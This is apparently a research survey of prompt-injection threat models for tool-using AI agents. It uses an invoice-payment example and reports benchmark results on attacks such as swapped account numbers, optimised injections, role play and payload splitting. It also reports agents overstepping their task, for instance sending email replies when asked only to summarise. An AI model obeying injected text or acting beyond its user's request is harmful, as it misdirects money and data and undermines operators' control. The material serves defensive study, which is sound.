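# Threat models for injected instructions in AI agents: direct, metadata-borne and camouflaged attacks

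## What is an action-selecting agent, and why can text redirect it?

An action-selecting agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly reads text and picks the next action, such as a search, a click, a payment or a reply. Assistants that handle email, browse the web or write and run software work this way. The model's context is all the text and images it receives when it picks an action. This context usually includes content written by the operator (the company or developer that deploys the assistant), the user, and strangers whose emails and web pages the assistant opens. Prompt injection means placing attacker-written content in the context so that the agent acts against the wishes of its user or operator.

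Suppose a user asks such an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant can search and read the user's email and make payments from the user's bank account. An attacker wants the money sent to a different account. The attacker has no password to the mailbox or the bank and cannot alter the assistant's software, but can write text that the model may read before the assistant pays.

### One turn of the agent loop

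The operator's text comes first, and consists of a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for the deployment, and a set of tool descriptions. Each description gives a tool's name, an explanation and a list of parameters, which the model uses to decide whether and how to call the tool. The user's message follows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, describes what happens next. The model calls a tool by generating a message addressed to it. The software runs the tool, appends the response to the conversation, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends the turn. The model only writes text, and the surrounding software carries out any action on a mailbox or bank account.

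Paying the invoice might take four passes. On the first, the model sees the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and it writes a call to the email search with the supplier's name. The software returns a list of senders, subjects and dates. On the second pass, the model calls the tool that opens a message, and the invoice enters the context with an amount, a due date and an account number. On the third, the model writes a call to the payment tool with those details. The bank's confirmation comes back, and on the fourth pass the model reports to the user and stops. The account number, the most important detail in the payment, came from a document that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

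Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, messages from other agents, memory. Each step of the loop is then a function of these parts. For Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, its output is either nothing or a pair (f, args), where f names a tool and args holds the values that go with the call. They keep the history of earlier calls apart from freshly retrieved text; with both folded into d, one turn looks like this:

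(f, args)ₜ = A(s, u, dₜ), and dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + oₜ

A is the agent and oₜ is whatever the tool returned. While the agent works on a single request, s and u stay fixed and d grows, so the share of the context that outsiders wrote tends to rise as the task goes on.

This notation has no separate symbol for tool descriptions. They usually sit beside the system prompt, and it is reasonable to count them as part of s when the operator wrote them. But agents can also load tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and their descriptions. In that case, the model reads text written by a third party before the user's request, and that text belongs in d. Memory, meaning notes that the software saves in one session and loads into later ones, also belongs in d, because a note may have come from a line in somebody's email.

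### Why nothing in the input separates instructions from data

Web developers have dealt with a problem that looks similar. In SQL injection, an application pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor can type database syntax into a form field and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application sends the command with placeholders and sends the values separately, so the database engine determines what the command does before it processes the input, and cannot interpret any of that input as an instruction.

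In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no counterpart to this cure. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, with no separate mechanism for commands. The system prompt, the request to pay and the text of the invoice all influence that prediction in the same way.

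Chat software uses special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which passages came from a tool. Developers train models to treat those passages differently, but nothing enforces the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical neutral passages wrapped in different markers, so that the probes could learn only from the markers. When they ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening, the style of the text overrode its label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's.

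Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the same probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most. The correlation is steep, but it doesn't show that confusion causes attacks to succeed. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the markers' learned representation does carry authority in most of the open-weight model families tested, but models learn this in training and it isn't guaranteed to hold.

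Models often ignore injected commands, and Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations. A model may perceive that a passage came from a web page and treat it as information, however the attacker words it. Or it may recognise a kind of attack it saw in training and refuse it. Only the first ability would carry over to new kinds of attack, and they think the evidence points mostly to the second. Ying and colleagues also observed that agents built on the older models GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 can often identify an injection when asked directly, yet still act on one in the middle of a task.

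David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a privileged component that an outsider without those privileges manipulates into acting on the outsider's behalf. The invoice assistant fits this description because it is allowed to move money and the attacker is not, so the attacker uses its permission. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. His claim is only about the model. Ordinary software around it can still refuse a payment, whatever the model has read.

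### The intended order of authority

Nothing in the input enforces a ranking of instructions, so developers write one down and train models to follow it. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts the company's own fixed rules first, followed by its system-level messages, the developer who builds the application (called the operator here), the user, and defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and file attachments come last and have no authority, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, gives operators somewhat more trust than users, but says the order is not strict because users have some entitlements that no operator can remove. The two companies agree on retrieved content. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Anthropic wants its model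 to note that the email contains them and keep acting for the user.

Damianakis and Psounis condense several such vendor documents into tiers. Applied to the invoice, their ranking comes out as follows.

| Part of the context | In the invoice example | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | Standing rules for the assistant | High |
| Operator's own tool descriptions | What the payment tool does and needs | High |
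| User's message | The request to pay | Medium |
| Text quoted inside the user's message | A supplier's email that the user pastes in | None |
| Tool descriptions from an MCP server | An add-on that reads PDF files | None |
| Tool outputs | Search results and the invoice | None |
| Memory that the software extracted by itself | A note about the supplier from last month | None |

The tool descriptions in the two rows look alike and may appear next to each other in the context, but one ranks above the user and the other ranks below everyone.

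"None" is also only a default. OpenAI lets users and developers delegate authority to a source, sometimes implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. In other cases, the model has to judge. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. A request to pay an invoice also delegates authority, because the user wants the assistant to take the amount and account number from the invoice. The assistant can't do the job unless it lets that retrieved text influence its actions. The model has to judge how far the delegation extends, and an attacker's text can influence that judgement too. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect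 the Model Spec.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get past the model's safety training and obtain content that the model learned to refuse. Prompt injection is defined by how it works. Attacker-written text x enters either the user's message u (a direct injection) or one of the segments in d (an indirect injection) and overrides the instructions of the operator or the user. Because models choose their words partly at random, an attacker looks for the x that is most likely to succeed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of fifty tokens, too many to test.

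Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks only the shop's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. Someone might also get forbidden instructions out of a model with no system prompt by asking it to play a late grandmother telling bedtime stories. Damianakis and Psounis count this only as a jailbreak, because there is no system prompt to override. Usage has shifted, since Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) had used the same trick as their introductory example of a prompt injection in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*.

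The narrower definition is more useful for the invoice. No model is safety-trained to refuse bank transfers, and the user has asked for one. The attacker only needs the model to take a permitted action that benefits the wrong person, which requires no forbidden content.

### Where the idea came from

Accounts differ on who discovered the problem and who named it. According to Rossi and colleagues, researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 by May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI privately. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter that spread widely. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) then described two direct attacks: goal hijacking, which turns a prompt away from its original purpose, and prompt leaking, which extracts instructions the operator meant to keep hidden. In a well-known case of leaking in early 2023, a user got Microsoft's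 Bing Chat to disclose its rules and its internal name, Sydney.

In all of these the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues (2023) drew attention to indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves text where somebody else's assistant will later read it. The early demonstrations were often harmless, such as white text on a white web page that made a browsing assistant answer only in emoji. The potential harm grew once assistants could send email or move money. By 2026, Damianakis and Psounis could cite vendor-confirmed exploits, including one that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

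### Changing the action or changing its arguments

Because an action is a pair (f, args), an attacker can profit from the invoice in more than one way. Injected text might add an action, so that the assistant pays the supplier and then makes a second transfer. It might replace the action, so that the supplier gets nothing and the assistant sends the money out another way. Or it might keep the same tool and change one argument, the account number.

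An altered argument is by far the hardest change to notice from the outside. An added transfer shows up as an extra step, but if only the account number changes, the assistant searches, reads, pays and reports as it would without an attack. Ying and colleagues' defence examines every proposed call before it runs. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified or the task has already established. The third check is meant for altered arguments. Their example is an assistant that sends an email, as the user asked, but to a recipient the attacker has substituted.

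The user in that example had named the recipient, so the agent's choice of recipient could be checked against the request. Someone who asks an assistant to pay an invoice will usually name the supplier but leave the assistant to find the account number in the invoice. If an attacker wrote the invoice, that number is the attacker's, and only a separate record, such as the account that received last month's payment, would expose it. This version of the attack doesn't need any text that reads like a command. A false account number is data, so a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still send the payment to it.

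## What does a threat model assume about the attacker?

A threat model states what the attacker wants and what the attacker can write, know and observe. Without these details, a claim that an assistant resists prompt injection means little. Suppose an attacker wants to redirect a user's payment to a supplier. If the attacker writes the supplier's invoice, they only have to enter a false account number. If they can only send the user an unrelated email, their job is harder, because the email has to change a payment it has nothing to do with. An assistant might resist the second attack and fail against the first. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model.

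### What the attacker can write

Write access means which parts of the context the attacker can set. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) covers the two basic cases. Its direct attacker is the user, who sends a limited number of messages. Its indirect attacker is a content publisher, who edits one tool response or outside file while the user's task stays the same.

Indirect attackers usually control only a small part of the context. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses the standard setting, in which the attacker injects instructions through tool results and cannot change the system prompt, the user's message or the tool schemas (the formal part of a tool description, which lists the parameters). A defence that passes a test in this setting might still fail against a malicious tool description, because the test doesn't include one.

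Access to a single document can also be partial. The attacker in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) can insert text at set places but cannot edit, delete or reorder what is already there. On an invoice, this attacker could add a line with a new account number, but the supplier's real number would stay on the page and the model would receive both. The supplier, who writes the invoice, could replace the number. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, lets attackers change only text they own or control. This rules out anything the user typed, anything the agent generated and any field the platform fills in itself, such as the time an email arrived.

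Most of these attackers have to plant their content before the agent starts work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, the attacker can plant it in places such as a public code repository's README, but has no access to the user's input.

How a system labels its sources also affects what access an attacker needs. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compares an email from outside an organisation with the same text from an internal sender. Anyone can send the external email, but an attacker must be an insider or take over a trusted account to send the internal one. Defences that restrict only outside content will let the internal email through.

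### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the model, the user's task, the format of the data the agent reads and the defences around it. Security engineers often follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out.

Studies of agents apply this principle unevenly. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the agent's design and the defence, and in some tests the user's task. In the benchmark built for Amazon in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the public structure of the environment and the kinds of decision for which an agent might consult the attacker's document, but not the user's exact request. In *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), by contrast, the attacker knows the exact request but never sees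 the system prompt and knows nothing about the defences.

These choices affect what a success rate means. Damianakis and Psounis call their own setting deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and every failed attempt is a chance of getting caught. They don't offer their numbers as estimates of real-world risk. Zhang and colleagues give their attacker less information, but their test is still generous in one respect. Someone who doesn't know the user's request can't be sure that the agent will ever face the decision that the attack targets, so they pair every attack with a request that leads to it. In practice, the chance of success would be

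P(success) = P(agent faces the decision) × P(success | agent faces the decision)

and the benchmark measures only the second factor.

### What the attacker can try and observe

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and look at the results. Some black-box attackers also see the probability the model assigns to each possible token, while others see only the final text.

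An attacker who can query the model doesn't necessarily see what happens to the planted text. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant, for example, may never learn what it did with the message. Damianakis and Psounis, by contrast, tell their attacker after every attempt whether it worked, and provide a transcript of the user's request, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the visible replies. The attacker in *ContextLure* (2026) can see part of an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent. This attacker can't change the conversation and gets only one injection, but the injection can refer to things that happened in the conversation.

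A fixed attack is one that the attacker writes in advance and never revises. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack against it, which can greatly increase the success rate. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computing power it would take.

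An attacker can adapt to an agent before the attack begins. Wang and colleagues call their attacker passive because it inserts the text before the agent starts and doesn't interact with the agent while it works. But a second language model first revises the text over as many as twelve rounds, each time using information about what the agent did with the previous version. In effect, the threat model assumes that the attacker has a copy of the agent to test on.

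### What the attacker wants

Attackers may want to change what an agent does or to obtain data it can read. Wang and colleagues divide attacks on actions into two categories. An action-deflection attack redirects a change the agent would make anyway, such as by sending a payment to the wrong account. An action-injection attack adds an action, such as emailing out the user's password. When they attacked agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps, deflection succeeded more often than injection.

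How a threat model defines the attacker's goal also determines what counts as a successful attack. *CounterSteer* counts a run as a compromise if the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, with the attacker's content, or puts that content in the argument the attacker targeted. If injected text leaks into another legitimate call, the paper records the leak separately. A looser definition would give a higher attack success rate for the same runs.

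### Separating access to the model from knowledge of the task

Most experiments fix all of these assumptions, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) varied two of them, the attacker's access to the model (white-box or black-box) and the attacker's knowledge of the task. A single-task attacker knows the user's exact request and the state of the environment, including file names. A task-universal attacker knows neither and needs one piece of text that works across many requests.

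Both are search problems. With the context written as ⟨s, u, d⟩, let y be the output the attacker wants and d + x the data with the attacker's text x added. The single-task attacker looks for the x that makes y most likely:

x* = argmaxₓ P(y | s, u, d + x)

The task-universal attacker looks for the x that does best in total over a set of practice tasks, numbered i:

x* = argmaxₓ Σᵢ P(yᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ, dᵢ + x)

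Hofer and colleagues ran the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each domain and tried every combination, which gave 80 pairs. In AgentDojo, an attack's success is measured by the state of the environment afterwards, such as whether money moved. The task-universal attackers practised only on 18 pairs from the three domains other than travel.

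The white-box attacks used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which surrounds the attacker's goal with 30 tokens and repeatedly swaps them, using gradients to pick the swaps. The result mostly looks like gibberish. The black-box attacks used TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which one language model writes candidate injections, another scores the agent's response, and the search continues from the best candidates. Each search ran four times, and each resulting text was tested six times. The targets included Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5, the frontier model at the time.

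| Target and access | Single-task success | Task-universal success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, white-box (GCG) | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, black-box (TAP) | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, black-box (TAP) | 4.5% | 4.7% |

Knowledge of the task made almost no difference to these averages. Hofer and colleagues suggest this is because the agent's context already contains most of what an attack needs, including the tools, how to call them and the state of the environment. The injected text only has to steer the model towards using it.

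But attackers without that knowledge need other advantages. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, single-task success against Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, and task-universal success fell much further, from 45.2% to 10.7%. Familiarity with the domain also mattered, at least against the stronger target. Task-universal attacks on GPT-5 still worked on new combinations of tasks within the practice domains but never succeeded on the travel tasks. The averages also don't show how many pairs each kind of attack worked on. Against GPT-5, task-universal attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with only about 14% for single-task attacks.

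The comparison between white-box and black-box access is harder to interpret because the experiment compares two search methods as much as two levels of access. The black-box attacks succeeded almost twice as often, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-guided swaps with random ones in two of the domains, the attacks did about as well as before (33% against 25%), so the gradients seem to have contributed little. An attacker who has the weights would probably do better to run TAP than GCG.

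Being able to query the actual target mattered more. Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on other models. The texts succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for the task-universal texts. They tested transfer only with GCG and one source model, so we don't know whether the plain-language attacks that TAP finds would transfer better.

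### Who has authority over the invoice

None of these assumptions is enough to determine whether a particular change to an invoice is an injection. To decide that, Wang and colleagues ask who owns each piece of text and what that owner is entitled to decide.

They start from the actions the task requires. A necessary write is an action that changes the environment and is needed to complete the task, such as the payment. A necessary read supplies information the agent needs for that write, such as the amount on the invoice. All other reads are accidental. One read can return text from several people, so they divide each tool output into segments with one owner each. If the assistant searches the mailbox and gets the invoice and four other emails, the invoice is a necessary segment and the other four are accidental.

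The owner of a necessary segment is a participant, and the owner of an accidental segment is a bystander. A bystander has no legitimate role in the task, so any harmful change that a bystander's text causes counts as an injection. A participant is supposed to influence the task, so Wang and colleagues apply the owner-authority rule, under which an attack counts as an injection only if its intended outcome goes beyond what the owner may claim or decide. Their toolkit applies this rule by testing whether the author could have produced the outcome by changing something the author controls.

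Suppose the supplier raises the amount on its bill from $900 to $1,100. This is an ordinary change to the data, even if the supplier is overcharging, because the supplier decides what its bill says. If the bill still says $900 but an unrelated email in the same search results gets the assistant to pay $1,100, that is an injection, because the email's sender has no say over the supplier's bill. The supplier can also commit an injection, for instance by adding a note to the bill that gets the assistant to forward the user's other emails.

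The rule depends on knowing who really owns a segment. A benchmark's designers know this because they assigned the owners, but an assistant may have only a sender's name, which a forger can copy. A forged invoice would then look like a participant's text, even though its author has no claim on the money.

The user can also limit a participant's authority. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer's figure is an injection because the user had assigned that decision to the order record. If the user had only asked why the buyer wanted a refund, a false reason would be misinformation, since the buyer is the right source for that answer. Likewise with the invoice, if the user says to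 pay the amount on the purchase order, a supplier who raises the bill exceeds the biller's authority.

### A CV that asks for the job

Wang and colleagues also apply their rule to a CV that a recruiter's agent reads. The rule allows a candidate to claim to be an expert in AI security, because candidates may describe their own qualifications, but it doesn't allow the CV to ask the recruiter to hire the candidate, because candidates don't make hiring decisions.

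This second verdict is less obvious than it looks, since nearly every applicant asks for the job in their cover letter. A false claim of expertise might also get the candidate hired, so the rule can't depend only on who gets the job. According to the toolkit's instructions, an attack works by persuading the agent to act, but a good CV is also persuasive.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats an instruction in outside data as necessary but not sufficient for an indirect injection. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that says to send a completed report to an address. That sentence is part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. On this view, a recruiter's agent does nothing wrong by reporting that a candidate wants the job. But if it puts the candidate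 at the top of the list because the CV said to, the candidate has made a decision that belonged to the recruiter. The rule therefore works best when the recruiter has stated some criteria that the CV could override.

In a harder version, the candidate writes in the CV that the human resources department has already approved the hire. Wang and colleagues class this as an injection too, because a candidate can neither grant such approval nor speak for the department. But the claim might be true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent often can't check this when it has to decide. If it rejects all such claims, it will ignore real approvals, and if it accepts them, an attacker can invent one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally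 that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The owner-authority rule gives a clear answer about the CV, but applying it will sometimes mean turning away a candidate who is telling the truth.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that a model may overstep the user's request with little encouragement. They asked Llama-3.3-70B only to summarise emails and gave it a tool for sending replies. It sent a reply in 54.0% of trials when the email claimed the assistant had prior authorisation, and in 49.8% when the email merely said an automated reply would be fine.

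People don't always agree about authority either. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators check 111 draft cases against three conditions. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker could plausibly have written the text and 98.2% on whether the outcome would be harmful, but only 84.7% on whether the user's request settled the decision against the attacker. Wang and colleagues leave this judgement to a language model and keep an attack when the model can't reach a verdict. This rule applies to the 94 of their 183 attacks that are in participants' text, so a few of those 94 may be requests a reasonable person would call legitimate.

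### The least access each attack needs

Attacks can succeed without many of the advantages that researchers give attackers. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, a plain instruction that had not been optimized by search succeeded against Qwen3-4B in about a quarter of the Slack trials and a fifth of the banking trials, though almost never in the other two domains. An attacker could write such an instruction without seeing the model, the user's request or the result.

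The table lists the minimum an attacker needs for each kind of attack. An attacker who puts instructions in a tool description needs the agent to load the tool. Camouflage changes only how the text looks, so the attacker needs the same write access as for an undisguised attack, plus some knowledge of what a reader or an injection detector will see.

| Assumption | Direct | Tool description | Tool output | Camouflaged |
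|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can write | The user's message | The description of one tool that the agent loads | One passage or field that a tool returns | Any of these, with enough control over form to hide, encode or reword the text |
| Knows | The general type of assistant | What sort of agent might load the tool | What sort of content the agent reads | Also what a reviewer or detector sees, or what normal content looks like |
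| Queries or observes | Nothing, though the user normally sees the replies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed or adaptive | Fixed is enough | Fixed is enough | Fixed is enough | Fixed is enough if the disguise suits the reader |
| Wants | An action or disclosure that the operator forbids | An action or disclosure that the user or operator doesn't want | The same | The same, without anyone noticing the text |
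| Least access in the invoice example | An account with the assistant | An add-on for reading PDFs that someone installs | The user's email address | The user's email address and a suitable disguise |

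## What if the instruction arrives in the user's message?

A direct injection arrives in the user's message, but the user isn't always the attacker. A customer who messages a shop's service agent to push for a refund the shop doesn't owe is the attacker. Someone who pastes a stranger's text into an assistant, or clicks a link that fills in the prompt, sends words they didn't write and may not have read. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, covers both cases with a single definition, in which the attacker "controls (or influences)" the user's input. The two cases need separate threat models because they have different victims and different warning signs.

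| | Malicious user | Honest carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Whoever wrote the pasted text or the link |
| Can write | Every user message in the conversation | Part of one message, or all of it if a link fills in the prompt |
| Can observe | The agent's replies | Usually nothing |
| Needs | An account or an open chat window | A user who pastes or clicks |
| Victim | The operator, and sometimes its other customers | The user |
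| What the user may request | Whatever the operator's policy allows, which is less than the attacker wants | Usually the very action the attacker wants |

In the last row, the honest carrier is harder to protect. A customer has no right to an unapproved refund, so an agent that knows the policy has grounds to refuse. But people are entitled to tell their own assistant to save a note or make a payment. Such a request passes any permission check, and its only fault is that the user didn't mean to make it. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data after reading a web page, describes a similar difficulty. The user's intent is unclear, whereas the uncertainty in a traditional confused deputy problem is about whom the deputy serves.

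### Customers who want more than the policy allows

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measured the malicious-user case in customer service. The benchmark has ten settings, including an airline, a bank, a hotel and a healthcare portal, with ten attack messages for each. Five models received a system prompt for the setting and one attack message, and Zhang kept only the first reply. The agents had no tools. Two of the five models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full agreement and execution). A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

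After adjustment for differences between settings and between judges, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. The messages belonged to five families:

| Family | What the customer does | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into innocent-looking parts for the agent to join | 26.2% |
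| Adversarial suffix | Adds pressure, nonsense characters or a link | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims a senior position or gives the agent a new role | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Encodes or disguises the request | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the agent outright to forget its rules | 10.2% |

The two judges ranked the families in nearly the same order. The obfuscation rate is less certain than the others because the Claude judge sometimes refused to score replies to encoded messages. The paper's main text says Zhang filled in the missing scores by hand, but an appendix says they were left out of the analysis.

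The setting mattered even more than the model. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on the airline agent and 28% on the hotel agent, but only roughly 4% on the healthcare portal and 2% on a second-hand marketplace. Each rate comes from only ten messages, so a different ten might change the order. Most of the system prompts also tell the agent to follow company policy without saying what the policy is. The airline agent's prompt, for example, allows goodwill only "within caps" but doesn't give the caps, so if the agent waives a fee, it may have guessed the policy wrongly.

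Because the agents had no tools, the benchmark measures success only by what they wrote. The scoring guide gives a 4 to a reply that agrees to the request but admits that the agent lacks the access to fulfil it. Such a promise may still harm the company, since Zhang points out that in many deployments the reply itself can authorise a concession. But the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have called the refund tool, what amount it would have entered, or whether the company's software would have rejected the call.

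A text-only test also can't show what other software does with the model's output. According to *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), a model that sits between users and a company's systems may turn a user's sentence into a tool argument, a database query or part of a web page, which ordinary software then processes. If that software has a long-known flaw such as SQL injection, the user may be able to reach it through the model, even when the agent's reply looks harmless.

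Zhang also stopped after one reply, as the paper acknowledges. Real customers can try again after a refusal, and payload splitting may work differently when the parts arrive in separate messages.

### Agents that can carry out the request

In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the customer argue back. They gave the agent 33 working tools connected to a simulated shop's database and a written policy that explicitly forbids what each attacker wants. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer, who can't see the policy or the tools and has to find the agent's limits through conversation. Each attack comes with a story, a personality and a list of tactics, such as claiming that an earlier agent approved the request, and the customer changes tactics in response to the agent's replies.

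For each attack, let F be the set of tools the agent must not use, e the database at the end of the conversation, and e* the database after a correct resolution. The agent fails if

(it called any tool in F) or (e ≠ e*)

Checking F catches calls to forbidden tools. Comparing the databases catches a permitted tool used with the wrong argument, such as a refund sent to the wrong destination. The comparison also penalises an agent that refuses too much. If the policy allows another solution, the customer asks for it after running out of tactics, and an agent that still refuses fails even though the shop has lost nothing. The failure rates can therefore exceed the share of customers who got something they shouldn't have.

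| Model | Attempt without a plan | Planned attack | Planned attack after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |

Without a plan, the same simulated customer knew the goal and the relevant facts but had no story or list of tactics to follow. A plan more than doubled the failure rate of three of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant of them.

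The last column covers conversations in which the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task. One customer asked the agent to let a registered person collect an order, which the policy allowed, and then to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address, which the policy didn't allow. Starting with a legitimate task raised the failure rate by an average of 17 percentage points.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the increase occurs because the honest task builds trust. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain it. In attacks of similar length on Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents failed 57.2% of the time after an honest request but 39.9% without one. Forgetting the policy doesn't seem to explain it either. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash received the full policy again just before the attack, they failed 51.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% without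 the reminder. These results fit the trust explanation, but they only rule out other explanations and don't measure trust itself.

*TACT-Bench* covers only retail. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents against malicious users in 14 domains, using simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. They judged whether an attack had succeeded by inspecting the simulated service afterwards, for instance to check whether a payment had gone through. Almost every agent refused when the user stated the harmful goal outright. Chen and colleagues then had an automated attacker rework each request over up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, kept the attacks that succeeded, and replayed them against eight combinations of model and agent software. Across 1,878 direct tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 26.9% for Claude Code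 with Sonnet 4.5 to 59.6% for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Since the researchers selected attacks that had succeeded against the stand-in, these rates measure how well strong attacks transfer to other agents, not how often an ordinary malicious user would succeed. Some attacks also combined the user's request with content planted elsewhere, such as in an email. The software around the model made a large difference too. With GPT-5.2, 58.8% of the direct attacks succeeded in OpenAI's Agents SDK, compared with 38.6% in OpenClaw.

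The most vulnerable domains here were not always the most vulnerable in Zhang's benchmark. Direct attacks on Claude Code succeeded in 3.8% of travel tasks and 75.1% of medical tasks, whereas Zhang's airline agents were the easiest to exploit and the healthcare agents were among the hardest. The models and attacks differ, so neither ranking reliably shows which industries are most at risk.

Chen and colleagues also found agents that carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. This happened often in agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit, probably because they send several tool calls at once without checking the consequences of each. A benchmark that checks only the reply would count these runs as safe, so text-only tests can make agents look better than they are, as well as worse.

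In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) compare attacks in the user's message with attacks in tool feedback, such as files, web pages and command outputs. They built 1,512 attack cases and ran each one three times on OpenClaw with eleven models. A language model then read the full record of each run, including the tool calls, and decided whether the harmful action had occurred. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 96.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

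| Where the attack text appears | Cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded |
|---|---|
| One user message | 40.9% |
| One piece of tool feedback | 13.6% |
| Several turns, through either channel | 51.3% |

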